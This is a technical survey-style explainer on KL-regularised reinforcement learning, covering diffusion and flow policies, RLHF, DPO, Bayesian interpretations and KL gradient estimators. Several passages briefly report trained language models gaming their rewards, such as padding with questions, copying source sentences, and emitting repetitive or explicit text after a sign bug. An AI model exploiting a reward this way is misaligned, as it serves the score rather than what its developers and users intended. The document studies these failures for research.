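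A low temperature puts most of the weight on a few records. At β = 0.01, almost all the weight in the table falls on the ten patients who took the high dose, so errors in their outcomes could determine the policy. Training also cannot show whether a slightly different dose would be better, because it uses only the values of recorded actions.

The trained policy may also choose actions that are not in the dataset. Continuous-control policies are often Gaussian distributions, which have a single peak. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (Nahim, Khan and Ju, 2026) gives the example of an obstacle that can be passed on either side. A Gaussian fitted to records of both routes has its peak between them, so the policy steers into the obstacle.

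### Diffusion and flow policies

Diffusion and flow models can represent action distributions with several separate peaks. A diffusion policy turns random noise into an action through a series of small denoising steps. A flow policy moves the noise along a learned velocity field, which gives a direction and speed at every point. During training, a recorded action is mixed with noise in varying proportions, and the network learns to predict the direction from the noise to the action.

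The difficulty is that the probability of a finished action is hard to compute, so the KL penalty is not directly available. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior-Regularized Diffusion Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, instead compare the policy and the behaviour model at every denoising step. Their method, BDPO, adds up the divergences along the path from noise to action. Each step is a Gaussian with the same variance σ² under both models, so its divergence has a simple formula:

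KL for one step = (distance between the two means)² / (2σ²)

Gao and colleagues prove that penalising divergence over the whole path leads to the same optimal distribution over final actions as penalising it over the final actions alone. The path divergence equals the divergence between the distributions of final actions plus the average divergence between the paths that lead to each action. The optimal policy changes how often each action occurs but keeps the behaviour model's paths to it, so the second term is zero. This relies on the starting noise being nearly independent of the final action, because the policy cannot control the starting noise.

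BDPO then treats the denoising steps as a sequence of decisions. It learns a value for each partly denoised action, equal to the expected Q-value of the finished action minus the remaining penalties. It can then train each step using the value at the next step, without differentiating through the whole path. The Q target also includes the next state's path penalty, as in BRAC's value penalty.

On D4RL, a standard offline benchmark where 100 is roughly expert performance, BDPO averaged 94.7 over nine locomotion datasets and 83.7 over six maze datasets. IQL averaged 77.0 and 63.0, and DAC, another diffusion method, averaged 92.9 and 76.7. Gao and colleagues took the other methods' scores from their original papers, so differences in tuning may explain part of the gap. In their own comparisons, replacing the diffusion policy with a Gaussian or deterministic one often lowered the final score,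 even after they retuned β. Reducing β generally improved results, but too small a value made them worse on one walking dataset.

### Adjoint matching

Another approach uses the slope of Q, meaning the direction in which a small change to the action would raise its estimated value. Zhou and colleagues write the exponential tilt in terms of gradients with respect to the action:

∇ log π*(a | s) = ∇ log π_ref(a | s) + ∇Q(s, a)/β

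Z(s) has disappeared because it does not depend on the action. The formula suggests generating actions as the behaviour model does, while also moving them towards higher Q-values. But Q is trained on finished actions, so its slope may be meaningless for an action that is still mostly noise. *Q-Learning with Scalar Adjoint Matching* (2026) explains that choosing each intermediate step requires knowing which change would improve the final action.

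To obtain this direction, *Q-learning with Adjoint Matching* (QAM; Li and Levine, 2026) generates an action from the current policy, adding noise along the way, and computes ∇Q/β at the finished action. It then carries this gradient back through the earlier steps using the derivatives of the behaviour model's velocity field. At each step, the training target is the behaviour model's velocity plus a multiple of the carried-back gradient. When training has fully converged, the policy's actions follow the exponential tilt. This result requires the starting noise to be independent of the final action, which the noise schedule ensures.

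Ordinary backpropagation would use the derivatives of the policy being trained, and errors can compound over many steps. When Li and Levine replaced adjoint matching with the equivalent of backpropagation and kept everything else the same, the average success rate on 50 tasks fell from 44% to 35%.

### Choosing the best of several samples

A simpler method draws N actions from the unchanged behaviour model and uses the one with the highest Q-value. The resulting distribution differs from the exponential tilt because it depends on how the actions rank, not on how far apart their values are. N replaces the temperature β in controlling how far the policy moves from the behaviour model. If no two actions have the same value, the divergence from the behaviour model is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 0.64 nats for 4 samples and 1.84 for 16. Choosing among the samples with probability proportional to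 exp(Q/β), instead of always taking the highest, would approach the exponential tilt as N grows.

Choosing the best of N sampled actions avoids training a policy against Q, but requires generating N complete actions for each decision. Zhou and colleagues compared this method with QGF, which adds the gradient of Q while generating a single action. At each step, QGF estimates the finished action in one large jump and computes the gradient there, which avoids evaluating Q on noise. On 20 manipulation tasks with the same Q-function, QGF did better than the best of 4 behaviour samples. The best of 16 performed similarly to or slightly better than QGF, but needed far more computation. QGF lets a user change β without retraining, but its shortcuts make it only approximate the exponential tilt.

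### Results on OGBench

OGBench is a set of simulated navigation and manipulation tasks. *Diffusion Policy Improvement with Proposal-Conditioned Refinement Flows* (Ha, Lee and Park, 2026) compared many methods on 50 of them, following Li and Levine's procedure. The table shows average success rates after offline training and after 500,000 further steps in the simulator. The figure for FAWAC comes from Li and Levine, who tested it offline only.

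| Method | Approach | Offline (%) | After online training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAWAC | Advantage-weighted regression with a flow policy | 8 | – |
| IFQL | Best of several behaviour samples | 34 | 49 |
| ReBRAC | Gaussian policy with a behaviour penalty | 40 | 64 |
| QAM | Adjoint matching | 44 | 70 |
| QAM-E | Adjoint matching followed by small edits | 46 | 85 |
| PReFlow | Best of several samples, then refined by a flow | 53 | 91 |
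| RQL | Values learned for partly generated actions | 55 | 80 |

FAWAC and QAM have the same optimal policy, so the gap in their results comes from how they are trained. Li and Levine attribute it to FAWAC not using the gradient of Q. FAWAC is only one implementation of advantage weighting, and its poor result on difficult tasks does not show that advantage weighting fails when good actions are common in the data.

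Results also differed widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On the largest ant maze, the Gaussian policy succeeded 57% of the time and QAM 18%. On moving two cubes, the Gaussian policy succeeded 9% of the time and QAM 64%. A flexible policy thus helped most in manipulation, where each decision was a sequence of five actions and the behaviour was more complex.

Ha and colleagues' PReFlow scored highest after online training, but QPILOTS-M, which uses the gradient of Q while generating actions, was close behind at 90%. The temperature is still important for the newer methods. When Li and Levine varied four settings of QAM-E, the temperature had the largest effect.

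### Good actions that are rare in the data

A KL penalty can suppress a good action because it is rare, even if the dataset contains many similar actions. Suppose the behaviour policy draws a motor's force from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. A force of 0.5 has a log-density 12.5 below the peak, so at β = 0.1 its Q-value must be 1.25 higher than that of a force of 0 before the optimal policy gives both forces the same density.

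QAM-E reduces this problem by letting a second policy edit each action within a fixed range. PReFlow changes the reference. It draws an action from the behaviour model and adds a refinement, with a KL penalty that pulls the refinement towards a Gaussian centred on zero. Ha and colleagues prove that the optimal policy is an exponential tilt of the behaviour policy smoothed by adding Gaussian noise to every action. In the motor example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 reduces the required advantage from 1.25 to 0.25. The algorithm differs slightly from the theory because it picks the sampled action with the highest Q-value before refining it.

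On a puzzle with a four-by-four grid of buttons, PReFlow succeeded 66% of the time offline, compared with 39% for QAM-E and 0% for QAM. Smoothing assumes that value estimates remain reliable a short distance from recorded actions. This is plausible for small changes in a motor's force, but less so when a slightly larger movement would knock an object over.

### An overconfident reference

The penalty can also fail because the behaviour model's uncertainty estimates are wrong. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) studied policies that learn online with a reference fitted to expert demonstrations. The reference was a neural network that predicted the mean and variance of a Gaussian over actions. In states far from the demonstrations, the predicted variance should have been high to reflect uncertainty about what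 the expert would do, but it was close to zero and shrank further as training continued. Maximum-likelihood training rewards a good fit to the demonstrations and does not constrain the variance elsewhere.

For two Gaussians, the KL divergence includes the term

(μ − μ_ref)² / (2σ_ref²)

where μ and μ_ref are the two means and σ_ref² is the reference's variance. If the means differ by 0.5, this term is 12.5 when the variance is 0.01 and 125 when it is 0.001. The gradient of log π_ref with respect to the action, at the policy's mean, grows from 50 to 500 in size. The penalty therefore pulls hardest towards the reference in unfamiliar states, where the reference's predicted action is often poor.

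To isolate the effect of variance, Rudner and colleagues fixed the reference's mean actions, which reached 60% of optimal performance, and set its variance to 0.01, 0.005 or 0.001 in every state. As the variance decreased, the KL penalty and the gradients exploded, and the policy learned more slowly or its performance collapsed. Variances below 0.001 caused numerical overflow.

They fix this by using a Gaussian process as the reference. It predicts actions based on how similar a state is to those in the demonstrations, and its variance grows as the similarity falls. The penalty is therefore strong near the demonstrations and weak elsewhere, so the policy can explore there. In a test where a simulated hand had to open a door, they gave several references the same mean actions and changed only how the variance was estimated. With the Gaussian process, the trained policy succeeded nearly 100%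 of the time. With neural-network estimates, including those from ensembles, it succeeded at most about 20% of the time.

The neural-network references in these experiments already had a minimum variance of about 0.01, which did not solve the problem. A minimum keeps the penalty finite, but the reference still pulls the policy towards poor actions in unfamiliar states. That pull weakens only if the variance increases away from the data.

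The full method reached a 90% success rate on the door task within 100,000 interactions, a quarter of the number needed by AWAC, an advantage-weighted method. On a simulated running task, one demonstration worked as well as 15. The extra computation raised the time per training epoch from 12 to 16 seconds with 1,000 data points, and to 47 seconds with 15,000.

The remedy suits online learning, where the policy can test its actions in unfamiliar states. Purely offline training usually computes the penalty only in states from the dataset, so the collapse in variance elsewhere affects it less. A policy deployed without further training may still reach unfamiliar states, and a wide reference there would not make its untested actions safer.

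## How does fine-tuning from human preferences use it?

Researchers trained sequence models with the KL-regularised objective before anyone combined it with a learned model of human preferences. Their reference was the pretrained model they wanted to improve, which already assigns a probability to every token.

### Melodies and conversations

*Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu et al., 2016) trained a small recurrent network on 30,000 songs to predict the next note of a melody. The network's melodies wandered, and 63% of their notes were excessively repeated. *Sequence Tutor* then rewarded the network for following rules of music theory, such as staying in key, and kept a frozen copy of the original network as the reference.

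The researchers first added only the log-reference term to the reward, then tried the full KL penalty, which also includes the entropy term. Both versions almost eliminated the repeated notes, and listeners clearly preferred both to the original network. Listeners did not significantly prefer one version to the other, so the experiment does not show that the entropy term improved the music. One reason may be that the researchers restored some randomness to the first version after training by sampling notes from a softmax of its action values. A network trained on the rules alone drifted so far that the frozen copy assigned its notes a probability of about 1 in 38, the same as choosing at random from the 38 options.

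The same method was less successful at designing molecules. The network could earn reward by writing a single nitrogen atom or a long chain of carbon, so the researchers had to add penalties for both. The final network produced valid molecules 35.8% of the time, up from 30.3%, but its score on one measure of drug-likeness fell from 0.68 to 0.42. Its molecules were simple and rich in carbon. The reference already gave such molecules high probability, so the KL penalty did little to discourage them.

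In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) applied the penalty to conversation. They collected 14,232 exchanges between people and more than 40 chatbots, then computed rewards from signs of enjoyment, such as positive sentiment, laughter and long conversations, plus a bonus for asking questions. They used this data to train a chatbot by offline reinforcement learning, with each token chosen from a vocabulary of 20,000. Without the penalty, the chatbot asked a question in every turn and always wrote the maximum of 30 tokens, much of it nonsense. With it, the chatbot wrote plausible sentences and became more cheerful and polite.

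Human raters scored each chatbot from 1 to 7 on five qualities. The best total was 14.7 with a KL penalty and 11.9 without one. People reacted more positively to the trained chatbots than to the pretrained reference, but did not rate their quality higher. The penalty prevented damage, but the rewards did not capture what makes a conversation good.

### Learning the reward from comparisons

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, replaced hand-written rewards with a reward model fitted to human choices. They started from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, in a version with 774 million parameters. Labellers read four continuations of a text and picked the best, and the reward model learned to predict their picks. The researchers rescaled its scores to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the original model's text. Reinforcement learning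 then maximised the average of

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

The penalty is therefore part of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for including it: it acts as an entropy bonus, it keeps the policy near the text on which the reward model is accurate, and it keeps the policy's output coherent and on topic. The third reason mattered because they had asked labellers to judge only style. One continuation from a model trained without the penalty began "!! These These These sound flowed instantly".

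With 5,000 comparisons, labellers preferred the fine-tuned model to the original in 88% of cases when the goal was positive sentiment and 86% when it was vivid description. With 60,000 comparisons, the summarisation models copied whole sentences from the source 98% of the time for news articles and 71% for Reddit posts. Labellers strongly preferred these summaries to human-written ones, but slightly preferred the first three sentences of the source to the models' summaries. The researchers suspected that some labellers were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy. A KL penalty cannot correct this copying, because copied sentences are fluent and receive high reward.

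A coding error provided a more vivid example by reversing the sign of the reward while leaving the model regularised towards natural language. Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned to produce only fluent, sexually explicit text.

### One training step

The training loop has changed little since these experiments. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes a loop that adds the reward model's score at the end of the response and applies the KL penalty at each token.

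In each training step, the current policy writes a response to every prompt in a batch, and the reward model gives each finished response one score. The frozen reference model then computes the probability it would have given each token in the response. Each token receives a reward of −β log(π/π_ref), and the last token also receives the score. The table shows these rewards for a three-token response with a score of 1.2, at β = 0.1.

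| Token | Probability under policy | Probability under reference | Charge | Reward | Return from here |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.069 | −0.069 | 1.171 |
| Second | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 1.241 |
| Last | 0.6 | 0.9 | −0.041 | 1.241 | 1.241 |

The last penalty is negative because the policy gave that token less probability than the reference did. Individual penalties can have either sign, but their average over the policy's own responses is β times the KL divergence, which is never negative. Training treats the penalties as constants when it computes the gradient. This gives the correct gradient on average for responses sampled from the current policy, though other ways of computing the penalty can bias the gradient.

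Next, a value model estimates the return expected at each point in the response. If it predicted 1.0 before the first token, the response turned out 0.171 better than expected, and this difference is the simplest estimate of the token's advantage. PPO raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers that of the others. *Back to Basics* (2024) gives the quantity that it maximises for each token as

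min(f A, clip(f, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

where A is the advantage and f is the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the batch. Once f exceeds 1 + ε for a token with a positive advantage, raising it further earns nothing. Clipping therefore limits how far one batch can move the policy, while the KL penalty limits how far the policy moves from the reference over the whole run.

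Putting the whole score on the last token means the value model must learn how much each earlier token contributed to it. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) attributes this arrangement to treating the whole response as a single action, which provides no reward for individual tokens, and proposes learning token-level rewards instead. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) keeps the per-token KL penalties and the final score but learns action values instead of using PPO's update.

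### Holding the divergence at a target

Ziegler and colleagues noticed that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended with quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and adjusted β after each batch:

e = (KL − target) / target, limited to the range −0.2 to 0.2

new β = β × (1 + 0.1e)

If the target is 10 nats and the measured divergence is 12, then e is 0.2 and β rises by 2%. A divergence of 15 also raises β by 2%, because e is capped at 0.2. One noisy measurement therefore has little effect, and doubling β takes at least 35 batches. A full run had about 2,000 batches, so β could still change substantially. The targets were 10 nats for sentiment and 6 for description, for continuations of 24 tokens.

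This controller adjusts the temperature β to reach a target divergence, much like the multiplier in the constrained problem. Unlike a constraint, it also acts when the divergence is too small, lowering β until the policy moves further from the reference policy. A target that the optimal policy cannot reach would drive β towards zero. In the running example, a target of 10 nats would do this, because the optimal policy's divergence never exceeds 2.303 nats.

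*Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) later used adaptive control, starting β between 0.2 and 0.4. The researchers discarded runs that ended with a KL divergence above 20 nats because, in their experience, large divergences accompanied repetitive text that exploited the reward.

Other developers keep β fixed. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 for news summaries and 0.03 for Reddit posts. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports 0.05, reduced to 0.0325 for larger reward models, and *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) cites a value of 0.001 from the AI company Anthropic. A smaller β does not necessarily mean a weaker penalty, because the reward models may have had different scales. With Ziegler and colleagues' rescaled rewards, a divergence of 10 nats at β = 0.1 reduces the reward by one standard deviation of the original model's reward.

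### Direct Preference Optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train on the comparisons without a separate reward model or any sampling during training. Their method, DPO, inverts the exponential tilt. Taking logarithms of the formula for the optimal policy and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

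Every reward function therefore corresponds to an optimal policy, and we can recover the reward from that policy if we know Z. Computing Z would require summing over all possible responses, which is infeasible for a language model.

Comparisons remove the need for Z. Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers response y₁ to y₂ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

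P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

A difference of 0 means an even split, and a difference of 1 means that 73% of choices favour y₁. Both responses answer the same prompt, so they have the same Z, and β log Z cancels when we subtract one reward from the other. This leaves the margin

m = β log [π*(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)] − β log [π*(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)]

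DPO replaces π* with the policy being trained, takes y₁ to be the preferred response in each recorded pair, and minimises the average of −log σ(m). This is the usual loss for fitting a reward model, with the policy's log-ratios in place of the reward model's scores.

Suppose that, in the running example, a labeller prefers the correct answer B to the wrong answer A. Training starts with the policy equal to the reference, so the margin is 0 and the predicted preference is 0.5. Now suppose that training raises B from 0.09 to 0.18 and lowers A from 0.90 to 0.72. At β = 0.1 the margin is

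0.1 × log 2 − 0.1 × log 0.8 = 0.069 + 0.022 = 0.09

and the predicted probability of preferring B is only 0.52. Doubling the probability of the better answer has barely changed the prediction. If 73% of labellers prefer B, the margin must be 1, which requires the odds of B over A to rise by a factor of e¹⁰, from 1:10 to about 2,200:1. This is the same ratio as in the exponential tilt for rewards of 1 and 0.

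The remaining probability has gone to answer C, whose probability has risen from 0.01 to 0.10. Its implied reward, β log 10 = 0.23, is now higher than B's 0.069, although no labeller compared C with anything. The loss depends only on the two responses in each pair, so it does not control where the rest of the probability goes. In reinforcement learning, the policy would eventually produce C and the reward model would score it.

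Each gradient step on the loss raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other, with a weight of β × σ(−m). The factor σ(−m) is 0.5 at the start, 0.48 in the case above and 0.27 once the margin m reaches 1, so pairs that the policy already orders correctly have less influence. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler method without this weight could cause the model to produce degenerate text.

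They also proved that this form of the reward can represent any preferences the Bradley–Terry model allows. Two reward functions predict the same preferences and have the same optimal policy if their difference depends only on the prompt. From each family of such functions, DPO uses the one for which Z = 1. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled sentiment better than PPO and matched or outperformed it in summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

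DPO and RLHF share an optimum if the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the comparisons cover every response well and both methods are trained to convergence. Real datasets often have only one judgement per pair of responses. If the only comparison between responses A and B favours B, the DPO loss keeps falling as A's probability approaches zero, whatever the value of β. A reward model fitted to the same comparison would also widen the gap between the two rewards without limit, but developers usually stop training early. Ziegler and colleagues, for example, made a single pass through their data. The gap then stays finite, and β limits how far the policy moves in response.

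Choosing β normally means training a model for each candidate value, but two models, the reference and one trained at β, are enough to estimate the optimum at other temperatures. If the trained model is optimal at β, mixing the two models' log-probabilities with weights 1 − λ for the reference and λ for the trained model, then normalising, gives the optimum at temperature β/λ. This is the same mixture that extrapolates beyond a teacher in distillation, with the trained model as the teacher. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) applies it to the scores for each token, where it is approximate, and uses the result to set β separately for each training pair.

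The inversion can also measure changes that involve no training. *EXACT* (Yu, Xing and Xue, 2026) adds descriptions such as "Direct" or "Concise" to a user's prompt. It treats the prompted model as the new policy and the unprompted one as the reference, then chooses the descriptions that most favour the responses the user previously preferred.

### Fine-tuning as Bayesian inference

The optimal policy has the form of a Bayesian posterior, with the reference distribution as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) argues that this view best explains why KL-regularised fine-tuning works.

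Their proof applies Levine's idea of conditioning on success to whole responses. We subtract the largest reward from every reward, so that exp(r/β) is at most 1, and define exp(r/β) as the probability that a response succeeds. In the running example at β = 0.1, B and C always succeed and A almost never does, so a response drawn from the reference succeeds about 10% of the time. The reference conditioned on success is exactly the optimal policy, so maximising the objective is variational inference with this posterior as the target.

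On this account, the penalty follows from having a prior. Without the penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring responses, which Korbak and colleagues call distribution collapse. Their blog version, *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, includes the example of a model rewarded for any text that mentions Paris. The trained model mentions Paris as often as it can, even though one mention earns the full reward.

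The Bayesian view also separates the choice of a target distribution from the method of reaching it. Fine-tuning is one method. Another is to sample from the reference and accept each response with its probability of success, which takes about ten samples per accepted answer in the running example. Developers could use this sampling method to check whether a target is what they want before fine-tuning. Ziegler and colleagues similarly estimated the optimal policy's reward by sampling from the original model and weighting each sample by exp(r/β). PPO fell well short of this optimum after 2 million samples, but longer training closed most of the gap. They could not draw enough samples to estimate the optimum at large divergences, where high-reward text is very rare under the reference.

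Korbak and colleagues go further and question whether reinforcement learning is the right framework. They argue that reward maximisation without a KL term degenerates, while methods that match a target distribution without reinforcement learning work well, and conclude that the matching explains the success. This is a good argument for paying attention to the target, but the target posterior can itself be narrow. At the low temperatures that GX-Chen and colleagues studied, a small difference in reward leaves the lower-reward answer with almost no probability, even if training reaches the posterior exactly.

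### Replies to the argument

Commenters on the blog version disagreed about whether randomness is worth preserving. One argued that the best action is usually not random, and that a developer who wants ten different answers should reward diversity directly instead of staying close to web text. This commenter thought the KL penalty was useful mainly because it maintains exploration and slows changes to the policy enough for the reward model to keep up. Another replied that human feedback may never be good enough to maximise safely, so staying close to existing text is a protection. On this view, a developer who wants a model that predicts the world also has good reason to prefer a conditioned version of the original distribution.

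The answer may depend on what the model is for. In their response, Korbak and colleagues distinguished between a model that makes decisions, for which the reference is only a means, and one that serves as a model of text or a store of knowledge, for which closeness to human writing may be valuable in itself. A coding agent that needs one working program is closer to the first kind, while a model that has to generate varied stories is closer to the second.

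The theorem also does not clearly cover some common practices. One commenter expected that a well-tuned PPO could do without the penalty, because it already limits the size of each update. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) doubts that the theorem applies to this kind of implicit regularisation, or to stopping the run at a chosen divergence. Although both methods keep the policy near the reference, neither defines a posterior that training would reach if it continued.

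### Rewards that are not likelihoods

The analogy with conditioning is exact when the reward is the logarithm of a probability. If r is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive and β is 1, the optimal policy is the reference conditioned on inoffensiveness. Most rewards do not represent log-probabilities. The proof needs rewards with an upper limit so that subtracting the maximum from r keeps exp(r/β) at or below 1. It can then treat exp(r/β) as the probability of "success", even though this success is not a real event that anyone observed.

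Under the Bradley–Terry model, a difference of 1 between two responses' preference-model scores means that people prefer the higher-scoring response with odds of 2.7:1. If exp(r/β) is treated as a likelihood, it favours that response by the same ratio at β = 1. At β = 0.1 the ratio is 22,000:1, equivalent to ten independent pieces of evidence, each with odds of 2.7:1. This increase comes from the developer's choice of β, with no additional evidence collected, whereas in ordinary Bayesian inference the data determine how far to move from the prior. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, therefore describes exp(r/β) as a pseudo-likelihood and the resulting distribution as a generalised posterior.

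Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account gives little help in choosing settings such as β and does not yet explain why reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during RLHF training. The exponential tilt produces this pattern when rewards under the reference are normally distributed. If their variance is v, the optimal policy raises the average reward by v/β at a divergence of v/(2β²), so the gain is √(2v × KL). But this formula describes optimal policies at different values of β, and the policies along a single training run need not follow it.

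In conversations, the posterior must also hold the user's behaviour fixed, as in the corrected version of Levine's derivation.

### Fitting the optimal policy directly

If the target distribution π* is known up to a constant, a policy π can be trained to match it without following the gradient of a reward. Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), discusses such distribution-matching methods alongside KL-regularised reinforcement learning. One of them, Generative Distributional Control, minimises the forward KL from the target to the policy, KL(π* || π). The optimum is still π* if the model can represent it, whereas using a forward KL penalty towards the reference changes the optimum. Korbak and colleagues report results comparable with KL-regularised reinforcement learning.

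Fan proves that a simple form of supervised fine-tuning minimises the same divergence. A developer samples responses from the reference, weights each by exp(r/β) and trains the model to imitate them. This is advantage-weighted regression from offline learning, applied to whole responses. In experiments on Qwen3 models with equal training budgets, this method performed about as well as standard ones. Methods that assigned credit at the same level, for example to whole responses, made nearly identical updates when the reference covered good responses well, but different updates when it covered them poorly.

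Coverage matters because the samples come from the reference. Of 100 samples in the running example, about 90 are answer A and have almost no weight at β = 0.1, so nearly all the training signal comes from the other ten. If the reference were right only once in 10,000 attempts, it would take about 10,000 samples to find one useful response. Fan concludes that these methods almost always need supervised training on good examples first. Reinforcement learning that samples from the current policy has the same problem at the start, but once it finds good responses, each update makes them more common in the next batch.

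## How is the KL penalty computed during training?

The KL divergence in the objective is an average over every response the policy could write. With a vocabulary of V tokens and responses of up to T tokens, there are about V^T possible responses. For a vocabulary of 100,000 and a length of 500, that is 10²⁵⁰⁰, which is too many to sum over, so training programs estimate the divergence from the responses they sample.

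At each position, a program can calculate the exact divergence between the policy's and the reference's next-token distributions by summing over the vocabulary. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models*, add up these exact values along a sampled response, instead of the log-ratios of the sampled tokens. Their estimate has the same average as the usual one and no more variance, and it is never negative. Storing the full distributions takes much more memory, though. At two bytes per probability, a vocabulary of 150,000 takes 300 kilobytes per position, or 3 gigabytes for a 10,000-token response, for each of the two models. Most programs therefore keep only the probability of the sampled token.

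### Three estimates from one sample

Let ρ = π_ref/π be the reference's probability of the sampled token divided by the policy's. The three common estimates are

k1 = −log ρ

k2 = (log ρ)²/2

k3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ

k1 is the log-ratio from the definition of the divergence, so its average is exactly right. However, it varies a lot from sample to sample, and it is negative whenever the reference gives the token more probability than the policy does. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, recommended k2 as a less variable alternative with a small bias, then showed how to remove the bias, which leads to k3.

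k3 is k1 plus ρ − 1. Averaged over the policy's samples, ρ is the sum of the reference's probabilities, which is 1, so the extra term does not change the average. It does make every estimate non-negative, because log ρ never exceeds ρ − 1, and it usually reduces the variance. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) gives these two properties as the reasons why GRPO uses k3.

Suppose the policy gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and the reference gives them 0.25 and 0.75.

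| Token | ρ | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.240 | 0.193 |
| Second | 1.5 | −0.405 | 0.082 | 0.095 |
| Average under the policy | 1 | 0.144 | 0.161 | 0.144 |

The true divergence is 0.144, so k1 and k3 are unbiased and k2 is slightly too high on average. k3 varies much less than k1 between the two tokens.

### Two parts of the gradient

An accurate estimate of the divergence does not guarantee an accurate gradient, and the gradient is what changes the policy. The average of an estimate k is the sum of π × k over all outcomes. Both factors depend on the policy's parameters, so the product rule gives two parts:

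∇E[k] = E[∇k] + E[k ∇log π]

Here ∇ is the derivative with respect to those parameters. The first part comes from the change in k for a given sample, and the second comes from the change in how often each sample occurs.

Tang and Munos (2025) point out in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that common training programs compute only one of these parts. If a developer adds k to the loss, which the program differentiates automatically, the result is only the first part, because this differentiation does not cover the random draw of the sample. If the developer subtracts k from the reward, the program treats k as a constant and multiplies it by ∇log π, which gives only the second part.

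In the two-token example, we can differentiate by the first token's logit, the raw score that the softmax converts into a probability. Raising this logit increases log π for the first token at a rate of 0.5 and reduces it for the second at the same rate. The true gradient of the divergence is therefore

0.5 × 0.693 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (−0.405) × (−0.5) = 0.275

It is positive because the policy already favours the first token more than the reference does.

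| Estimate | In the loss only | In the reward only | In both |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0 | 0.275 | 0.275 |
| k2 | 0.275 | 0.040 | 0.314 |
| k3 | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.275 |

When k1 is in the loss, its gradient is ∇log π, which averages to zero because the probabilities sum to one. The term therefore adds noise to training but no penalty, whatever the value of β.

k2 has the opposite strength to k1. It is biased as an estimate of the divergence, but its derivative is log(π/π_ref) × ∇log π, which has exactly the right average.

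With k3 in the loss, the gradient is 0.25, which is the gradient of the forward KL. Tang and Munos show that this match is accidental. The estimate k1 + λ(ρ − 1) has the correct average for any λ, but in the loss its gradient is λ times that of the forward KL. So only the ρ − 1 term, which Schulman added to reduce variance, restrains the policy. Tang and Munos call this a bug. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) treats the direction of the KL as a design choice and derives a matching loss for each direction.

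Putting k3 in the loss changes the optimal policy, whether or not this is intended, because the forward-KL optimum leaves more probability on wrong answers at low temperatures than the reverse-KL optimum does. Tang and Munos confirmed the difference in a simulation with 100 options, where training with k3 in the loss converged to the forward-KL optimum.

k3 in the reward is the most dangerous placement. Its gradient is that of the reverse KL minus that of the forward KL, here 0.275 − 0.25. When the policy is far from the reference, this difference can have the wrong sign. Take a policy that chooses between two options with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and a reference that splits evenly. The reverse-KL gradient is 0.198 and the forward-KL gradient is 0.4, so k3 in the reward gives −0.202 and training pushes the policy further from the reference. This happens because k3 is 2.39 for the second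 option and only 0.14 for the first. The policy already chooses the second option too rarely, and the penalty makes it rarer still.

Putting k1 or k3 in both the reward and the loss restores the full gradient. *EMA Policy Gradient* gets the full gradient from the loss alone by multiplying k3 by the ratio of π to a copy of π that the program treats as a constant. This ratio always equals 1, but its derivative is ∇log π, which supplies the part of the gradient that differentiating k3 alone leaves out. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* combines the value of k3 with the gradient of k2.

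### Single tokens and whole responses

For a response of many tokens, a penalty in the reward also accounts for the later divergence that a token leads to, while a penalty computed token by token in the loss does not. Suppose the policy and the reference assign the same probabilities to "Yes" and "No" as the first word, but after "No" the policy's later tokens diverge from the reference by 2 nats on average. At β = 0.1, a penalty in the reward lowers the return from "No" by 0.2, so the policy learns to write "No" less often. The token-by-token penalty in the loss is zero at the first word and has no effect on that choice. BRAC's value penalty and policy regularisation differ in the same way.

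k2 in the loss therefore gives the full gradient for a single choice but only part of it for a response. With k3 in the loss, the average gradient is the sum of the forward-KL gradients at the positions that the policy reaches. Tang and Munos note that no divergence between whole responses has this gradient.

The full gradient is noisier because it multiplies each token's ∇log π by a sum of many log-ratios. To reduce this noise without changing the average gradient, a program can leave out the log-ratios of earlier tokens, which the current token cannot affect, and subtract the average total log-ratio of the other sampled responses.

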